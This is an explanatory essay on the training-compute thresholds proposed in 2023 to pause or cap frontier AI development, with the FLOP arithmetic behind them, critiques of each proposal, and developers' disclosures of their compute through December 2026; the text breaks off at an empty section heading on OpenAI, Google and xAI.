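# The compute limits proposed for AI in 2023, and where frontier models stand now

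## What training compute is and how a limit on it would work

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes upwards of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). In 2023, people who were worried about advanced AI proposed forbidding or closely supervising any training run above a certain number of operations. Such a rule relies on a single number, so it matters a lot how people calculate that number and what they can infer from it about the model.

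Training compute is measured in total FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week when running at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. The proposed limits count total FLOP, so a thousand such chips running for a week would count the same as one chip running for a thousand weeks.

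### Counting the operations

A language model's training compute, counted in operations, is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, but this is a small share of the total unless the text is very long relative to the model's size.

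Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama team, 2024) reports both inputs, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta states. A single A100 at top speed would need nearly 3,900 years to do that much computation.

Llama 3.1 is a "dense" model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Many other models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks called "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters active for each token belong in the formula, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes Trinity Large in a table of compute estimates. That model has 400 billion parameters,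 but only 13 billion are active per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over a 10^25 limit. Trinity Large is about as big as Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on slightly more text, but used roughly a thirtieth of the compute.

Four levels of training compute matter most in the debate. The table converts each into time on one A100 at top speed and into rental cost at $1.80 an hour, the rate Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 for the newer H100 chip.

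| Training compute | Multiple of the level above it in the table | Time on one A100 | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | – | 5 weeks | $700 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 100 years | $700,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 1,000 years | $7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 10,000 years | $70 million |

The dollar figures are on the optimistic side, and they cover only the final big training run, not staff or experiments. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training compute of 1.4 × 10^21 for a small 760-million-parameter version of GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 for the full GPT-3 and 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 takes ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

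### The stages of training, and what counts

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text and other data. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but, as the Llama team put it, does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. The later stage, often called post-training, teaches it to do so and adds skills such as coding and tool use. For Llama 3, Meta kept this stage fairly simple, using example answers and comparisons between better and worse ones. It avoided more complex reinforcement learning (RL), which it considered less stable and harder to scale.

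Other developers have since leaned heavily on RL. The model attempts a task, receives a reward if the answer is good or the task is complete, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. (Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.)

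Figures from Kaplan's article, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), show how much RL adds. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single ability score built from many benchmarks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, reports a similar pattern across the field. The best score climbs nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the change came roughly when developers turned to RL and to models that reason at length. The timing alone doesn't prove that this shift caused the speedup, but it fits the OpenAI comparison well.

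This makes it hard to decide which operations a limit should count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that post-training usually took about 1% as much compute, and that downstream developers repeat it so often that measuring it every time would be a nuisance. They also accepted that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act instead include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before large-scale RL became normal. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule also fits RL badly, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, which also takes operations.

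Using a finished model, known as inference, also takes compute. By the arithmetic above, each token takes about two operations per active parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the training compute, but after some 47 trillion tokens inference has used as much compute as training did. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that for widely used systems, inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A developer can also use more inference compute to get better answers, by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning first, and a limit on training compute doesn't restrict this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI largely assume that capability comes from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to this kind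 of reasoning.

### Why more compute lowers the loss

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that actually comes next. More compute makes it possible to train a model with more parameters, which let it hold more patterns, and to train it on more text, which contains more patterns to learn, including rare ones that would barely appear in a smaller sample. Increasing only one of the two soon stops helping. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how, for any amount of compute, some split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss.

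Researchers usually describe the overall trend with a "scaling law", which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L is the loss, and L∞ is a floor set by whatever is truly unpredictable in the text. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05, in a version of the formula without a floor. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The law is an empirical pattern, and its constants differ from one setting to another.

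Small differences in loss, such as the 11% cut that ten times the money buys, go with large differences in what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave some of the company's internal numbers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Better methods also lower the loss without extra compute, which matters a great deal for any fixed limit.

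### The case for compute as a filter

One reason to regulate training compute is that developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, and has good reason to calculate the compute carefully because so much money is at stake. A regulator can therefore know the approximate figure in advance. Heim and Koessler point out that this allows strong security against theft to be in place during training.

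Limiting compute is also attractive because it depends on chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that this makes such runs hard to hide, and that governments can keep the chips from particular buyers. Very few companies can make the chips, the tools for designing them or the machines for manufacturing them. Firms that rent out computing power can also check how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

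A high threshold also affects few developers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, so a rule set at that level would not affect universities and small companies. This advantage shrinks as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

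The standard objection to a compute limit is that compute is only a rough proxy for harm. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but none of these relationships is exact. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Some skills also appear suddenly as compute increases. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

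Heim and Koessler concede nearly all of this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that it should serve only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crossed the level would have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler would leave narrow systems like AlphaFold 2 to other rules.

This seems a good answer to half of the objection, because if the filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. It is a weaker answer when the filter misses a dangerous model, because the tests that were supposed to correct the mistake never happen. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pretraining might come to matter less, but expected any shift to be gradual. By December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was saying that a 10^26 threshold on its own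 can miss capable models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now favours 10^25 for large developers, which would keep the filter but catch more models.

### Caps, oversight thresholds and the word "frontier"

All this concerns an oversight threshold, a level above which training is allowed but brings duties such as reporting, testing or audits. The 10^25 level in the EU's AI Act is an example. A compute cap is a level above which nobody may train at all. People discussing "compute limits" often fail to distinguish the two, although the proxy problem is much worse for a cap. Heim and Koessler hold that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional requirements, and a ban is neither light nor provisional. Someone who favours a cap could answer that testing comes too late if the danger lies in building the model at all, and that compute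 is one of the few things anyone can measure beforehand. Whether that is convincing depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the next model might be. Pachocki has proposed a mixed form, with limits based on loss and other measurements that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

"Frontier" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means the models with the most training compute. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, defined frontier models with a compute threshold. Elsewhere it means the most capable models, as in Epoch AI's list of systems that had the best ability score when they came out, which includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that June. When bigger pretraining runs were the main way to get a better model, hardly anyone needed to say which sense they meant. But the two senses can apply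 to different models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scores 149. It is clearer to use "frontier" only for the most capable models at the time of their release, and to call the biggest runs the largest by compute.

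## What was proposed in 2023, and at what level

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and most of the proposals that followed used either GPT-4 or the original ChatGPT as their reference point. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4 (outside estimates are around 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP), so anyone who wanted to set a numerical limit at GPT-4's level had to guess the figure. Some proposals gave a number, and others did not specify one.

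### From the open letter to the 10^24 cap

The earliest proposal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. The labs and outside experts were supposed to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter contains no FLOP figure, but the signatories quote an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute used for new models, and reply that this point has come.

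Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Staff at the Future of Life Institute partly answered this in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). They wrote that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs "exceeding some threshold", but they didn't name one. Elsewhere on the same page they describe the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". Power, size and compute are different tests, and a model can pass one and fail another, so there is no single right answer to which later models the letter would have stopped.

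Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article dated 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, which governments would lower as training algorithms became more efficient. The article gives no figure for the ceiling, but its call to shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the chips used for AI) suggests a level far below that used for GPT-4. Governments would also track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

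The researcher David Dalrymple then proposed two levels instead of one, combining an oversight threshold with a compute cap. Above a "Frontier threshold", state or international inspectors would have to supervise the training run as it happened, and could pause it if the model seemed to be getting dangerous. Above a higher "Horizon threshold", training would be prohibited unless a supermajority of an expert board and all the participating countries agreed to an exception. Dalrymple explained in detail how to count the operations but left the values of both thresholds blank.

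In October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or beat people at most intellectual work.) Member countries would make cloud-computing companies block any outside training run above a set size. The paper adopted Dalrymple's two thresholds, and a footnote suggested 10^24 FLOP as appropriate "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models". This justification is odd, because GPT-4, a frontier model at the time, had already used about 20 times as much.

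At the end of October, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed that number, 10^24 FLOP, as a global cap. They described it as "around the size of ChatGPT". Only the international facility could go above it. Below the cap they wanted a second, regulated tier, where a company could train a model only after giving regulators positive evidence that it was safe. They argue for the cap on the grounds that existing systems already do very well on exams such as the bar, that some leading developers expect AGI within a few years, and that new techniques keep getting more out of the same compute. These are reasons to have a cap somewhere, but they don't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25, and Miotti and Wasil call the figure only a starting point. They also warn that AGI might appear outside the facility if the cap is "too low", when that risk comes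 from setting it too high. Miotti's September 2025 revision of *Taking control* keeps both this mistake and the 10^24 cap.

A companion draft treaty set the lower edge of the regulated tier at 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the cap and only about $700 worth of chip time. Miotti and Wasil admit that AI experts do not yet know how to prove a model safe in the way they want. If regulators insisted on such proof, the tier from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP would be closed too, at least until someone worked out how to provide it. Miotti and Wasil correctly say that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, but the level that matters for a university group would be 10^21.

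The highest cap of the year came in November, when the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit in Amsterdam, published *AI Policy Proposals* (2023). It recommended limiting training runs to GPT-4's level, which it took to be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Within that limit, companies would have needed a licence for frontier models, with tests during and after training and outside audits. The Observatory also wanted to prohibit research that seemed likely to make frontier models more capable. It conceded that nobody yet knew how to keep a pause in place for more than a few years.

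People sometimes group the 2023 proposals with a definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" from PauseAI, a campaign group. A model meets the definition if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected to have abilities beyond GPT-4's. This wording comes from the version of the group's proposal dated 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024), so it is safer not to treat it as a 2023 text. One undated draft of PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong* uses 10^25 FLOP as the only test. By February 2025, the group had replaced the comparison with GPT-4 by a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models (PauseAI, 2025). On the usual estimate, GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would itself meet the 2024 definition.

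| Date | Author | Level | What happens above it | Does the level move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "More powerful than GPT-4", no FLOP figure | Six-month pause | No |
| 29 March 2023 | Yudkowsky | No figure | Indefinite ban | Down |
| 30 March 2023 | Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | 10^24 at the start of 2022 | No training run should exceed it | Up 58% a year |
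| By October 2023 | Dalrymple | Two levels, no figures | Supervision, then a ban by default | Up slowly, down after discoveries |
| 13 October 2023 | Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban outside one facility | Down |
| 31 October 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | 10^24, with regulation from 10^21 in the draft treaty | Ban outside one facility | Regular updates for new techniques |
| November 2023 | Existential Risk Observatory | 2.2 × 10^25 | Ban | Down |
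| October 2024 version | PauseAI | 10^25, 10^12 parameters or ability beyond GPT-4 | Ban unless safety can be guaranteed | No schedule |

### What counts towards the limit, and which way it moves

Most of these proposals simply refer to the size of a training run. Dalrymple's much more careful definition would count all the computation in the run's causal history back to September 2021. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the operations used to produce that model would count too. If another model wrote some of the training data, its training would also count, as would the training of any earlier model it depended on.

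This can greatly increase the total. Suppose a developer uses 10^23 FLOP to train a small model on text written by Llama 3.1 405B. The ordinary count is 10^23, a tenth of the 10^24 cap. Dalrymple's count adds the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama, which puts the small model at nearly 40 times the cap. Without this rule, a company could train one huge model and transfer much of its ability to small ones that stay under the limit.

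The rule would also be hard to apply. Dalrymple offered an exemption for developers who start from random numbers and use only data that provably existed before September 2021. Anyone using newer text would have to trace its source, and models may have written much of the text published on the web since ChatGPT's release. Read strictly, the rule would give almost every recent model a large total that no one could calculate exactly.

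Dalrymple adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers would count as one standard operation, two 16-bit numbers as 1.2 and two 4-bit numbers as 0.7, so that a developer couldn't get much more training under the limit just by switching formats. These weights were examples and were open to negotiation.

Hausenloy and colleagues expected better algorithms to make advanced models smaller and cheaper, so they proposed lowering the threshold over time. Yudkowsky and the Existential Risk Observatory also wanted it to fall. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a cap of 10^24 set at the end of October 2023 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^23 by December 2026 to hold ability constant. That is less than half of what the original GPT-3 used. Comparing current models with 10^24 is therefore a lenient test, because the people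 who proposed that cap meant it to be lower by now.

Dalrymple wanted the thresholds to rise by a tiny amount every day on a published schedule. If someone discovered a more efficient way to train, a neutral board of experts could vote to lower them. PauseAI instead added its test of expected ability, to catch small models that turn out to be dangerous. The group acknowledges in a later draft of *Pausing AI development might go wrong* that it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. Unlike a compute limit, the ability test therefore can't be applied before training.

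### A limit on growth

In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, published the day after Yudkowsky's article, Cleo Nardo proposed limiting the growth of the largest training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050, instead of fixing a maximum size. Nardo based the idea on the 2°C climate target, a simple number that people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies. Growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year multiplies the limit by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, so it rises 58% a year and doubles every 18 months. Nardo put the actual growth rate at the time at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or more than threefold.

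A growth rate only becomes a limit once there is a starting point. Nardo chose 10^24 FLOP at the beginning of 2022, which gives

limit = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022))

This puts the limit at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2023 and 10^25 FLOP in January 2027, so it is just under 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

GPT-4 was already far above the target when it was released. Nardo estimated its training compute at 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and calculated that, under the target, OpenAI could not have released it until March 2029. With an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the date would be August 2028. The proposal was in effect a moratorium on larger models for the rest of the decade, followed by slow growth.

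The limit is much higher if growth is counted from GPT-4 in March 2023. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the 3.75 years to December 2026 allow growth of 0.75 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 5.6. Multiplying GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 5.6 gives about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the limit from Nardo's own starting point at the same growth rate. At the rate of 0.5 that Nardo thought was current, the largest run would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by now.

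Nardo chose the early date because, if negotiators set the starting level on the day they reach agreement, anyone who wants a looser limit has an incentive to drag out the talks. One reader replied that the early date made adoption much less likely, since every company except OpenAI would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo pointed to nuclear non-proliferation, which worked even though some countries already had the bomb. The reader answered that those countries could threaten the others, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. I think the reader's argument was stronger politically, although Nardo was proposing a target, not a treaty.

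The post also suggests measuring compute by what Nardo calls the "effective training footprint", which includes the training of any base model the developer started from. This measure adjusts for better algorithms by raising the count instead of lowering the limit. If a new method reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute, every run that uses it counts triple. So whenever efficiency improves by more than 58% a year, the raw number of operations a developer may use goes down, even though the official limit is going up. The 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 figures above don't include this adjustment, so they are the most permissive versions of the target.

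### How far the authors differed, and who wanted no cap

The highest numerical cap was 22 times the lowest, but the larger disagreement was over the purpose of a limit. The open letter's signatories wanted a short pause to write safety rules, after which training could resume. Yudkowsky wanted training to stop for decades. Miotti and his co-authors wanted the most advanced work to continue in one place under international control. PauseAI rejected that idea as a single point of failure.

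Many people working on AI safety supported none of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, from July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for safety standards, reporting to governments and ways to enforce compliance, but not for a ban. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists other supporters of thresholds from that year, including Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, who wanted a national registry of large models, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who wanted companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities. A registry needs a threshold to determine which models it covers, but it doesn't stop anyone from training them.

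Others wanted pauses to depend on a model's capabilities rather than its compute. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, other developers pause related work, and they resume only after meeting certain safety conditions. Anthropic and the testing organisation ARC Evals favoured company policies built on similar tests. Miotti and Wasil objected that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, and nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities to test for. This is the main disagreement between those who wanted a cap and those who wanted tests. Good tests would allow a lot of harmless work that a cap would stop, but with poor tests a developer may discover too late that a model is dangerous.

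### The overhang objection and other replies

The best-known technical objection to a pause is the "hardware overhang". Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much bigger models as soon as it ended. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher whom PauseAI quotes at length, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once could cause an abrupt jump in AI ability, leaving society less time to adapt than steady progress would.

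PauseAI replied that it would also pause improvements in hardware, and that nobody should lift the pause before they know how to build safe AI. The second point doesn't really answer Belrose's objection, which applies to a pause that ends too early because a government changes its mind or a treaty collapses. The people who designed the pause may have no say in that. Pausing hardware would help, but it would extend a rule about a few training runs to much of the chip industry.

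Dalrymple's daily increases are a better answer, because the limit never rises suddenly. Nardo's target has a similar advantage. It allows training runs to grow 100-fold over ten years, against Belrose's figure of a 16-fold improvement in chips, so a developer at the limit would have to spend about six times as much by the end. One reader had argued that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rough doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, to avoid a permanent overhang. Another pointed out that a doubling every 18 months already does this. A fixed cap doesn't allow for this growth, and a falling one makes the overhang larger, since the gap between what is legal and what is possible widens every year.

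The size of the hardware overhang also depends on how long the pause lasts. On Belrose's assumption, chips improve by a factor of only about 2.3 in three years. The six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have produced almost no overhang.

Critics also worried that other countries or secret projects would get ahead. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which is reasonable but doesn't support an indefinite cap. PauseAI relied on a treaty backed by sanctions, with military action in extreme cases, and on the tracking of chips, whose supply depends on the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. It thought that groups outside government could not secretly gather enough computing power to build AGI until at least a decade after the big companies could build it. That estimate assumes the compute needed does not fall quickly, whereas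 others wanted a falling cap because they expected it to fall.

Even readers who feared AI disagreed about using military force to enforce limits. In the discussion under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader accepted that Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone who thought catastrophe was more than 99% likely. The reader put the chance below 20%, and so thought it "absolutely insane" to bomb Chinese data centres and risk nuclear war. Another reader mentioned Israel's airstrikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which started a war. A third pointed out that China, unlike those two countries, has nuclear weapons.

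## What developers have disclosed about their training compute

Checking a model against any of these limits requires knowing how many operations were used to train it, and often only the developer knows. Some developers publish the total, or the two numbers needed to calculate it. The companies with the most capable models had mostly stopped publishing these figures by the end of 2023. Anthropic released partial information about its training compute in December 2026, which considerably changed what was publicly known.

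### Totals that developers state or that follow from their reports

Inflection AI, a start-up best known for its chatbot Pi, announced in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100 chips, using about 10^25 FLOP. That was about ten times the global cap of 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and Wasil had proposed three weeks earlier.

More often, the total can be calculated from the number of parameters and training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above every numerical cap proposed in 2023. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above 10^24 but about a third of 10^25.

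DeepSeek also reported that pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which allows a rough check. Each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second, about a third of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is believable for a large run.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 2023 | – | – | 10^25 (stated) |
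| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

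The last five models in the table use the mixture-of-experts design and fall between 10^24 and 10^25, so the 10^24 cap would have prohibited them and a 10^25 threshold would not have covered them. However, if DeepSeek doubled both the active parameters and the training tokens of DeepSeek-V3, the total would quadruple to 1.3 × 10^25, which is above that threshold.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters but can't tell from the weights how many tokens it was trained on. If the developer doesn't disclose that number, outsiders have to estimate. The derived totals in the table also cover only pretraining. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took about 5,000 of nearly 2.8 million chip-hours, but it matters much more for models whose developers rely heavily on RL.

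### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote this in an article about measuring AI progress, and McCandlish in a post on X. Many of the models under that level used considerably less. McCandlish said they include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs.

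According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. This makes the disclosure much more informative. If the figure excluded RL, a company could follow a modest pretraining run with an enormous amount of RL and still truthfully report a low number.

Some outside estimates had been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about model sizes on LessWrong, had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov halved the estimate of the chips involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov also now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic rather than 8-bit, which gets fewer operations out of each chip.

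In March 2025, Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic said that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but 21 months later most of the year's releases were still below 10^26 FLOP.

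According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's explanation is that training methods have improved so quickly that compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his prediction that if AI keeps making AI research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever doing a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks this could be true even of a developer that doesn't limit the speed of its own research.

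This claim is stronger than the one about 2026 and easier to doubt. Staying at the frontier means keeping up with other developers, who can also improve their methods. If two companies have equally good methods and one uses ten times the compute, that company should end up with the better model. Kaplan's prediction therefore seems to depend on either a lasting lead in methods or methods that improve so quickly that a few months' head start helps more than ten times the compute. The second is at least possible, given how much Anthropic appears to have achieved below 10^26.

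Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The totals for released models already include RL, but presumably much of the extra compute goes on trying out RL methods and tasks before the final run, which those totals would not include.

### What the statement leaves open

Anthropic has not named the models that went over 10^26. "Most" could mean nearly all or only slightly more than half, and a small, cheap model such as Haiku 5.5 counts as much as Fable 5.2, which was the strongest Claude model when it was released. The phrase about pushing the frontier does rule out the possibility that only the small models were below 10^26.

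Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with the Mythos and Fable models being above 10^26, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too. The models below 10^26 would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. If that is right, the models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 were mostly Opus models from earlier in the year, and Anthropic's best models still needed bigger training runs. If Nesov is wrong and one of the Fable models was under 10^26, the disclosure weakens the case for a compute limit at 10^26 much more. Whether any Fable model was under 10^26 is probably the most useful fact Anthropic could add.

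It is also unclear whether any of the 2026 models used less than 10^25. "Considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or a tenth of that. IT之家 reported that McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold Anthropic now favours to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that some used between 10^25 and 10^26. Haiku models might well have used less.

The statement gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the models are above 10^24 FLOP either, but the training cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that they are. At the optimistic rental rate used earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, and $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25. Even if Anthropic got only a quarter of that out of its chips, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have used around ten times the 10^24 cap. A stronger model from 2026 could in principle have used less, but a drop below 10^24 would be surprising because the company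 had just said that its models would get much bigger.

The statement also covers only models that Anthropic has released. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is the strongest model in use inside the company. 机器之心 reports their test results in detail, but Anthropic gave no compute figure for any of them. This gap matters because most of the 2023 proposals would have restricted training itself, whether or not the model was released.

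### What OpenAI, Google and xAI have said

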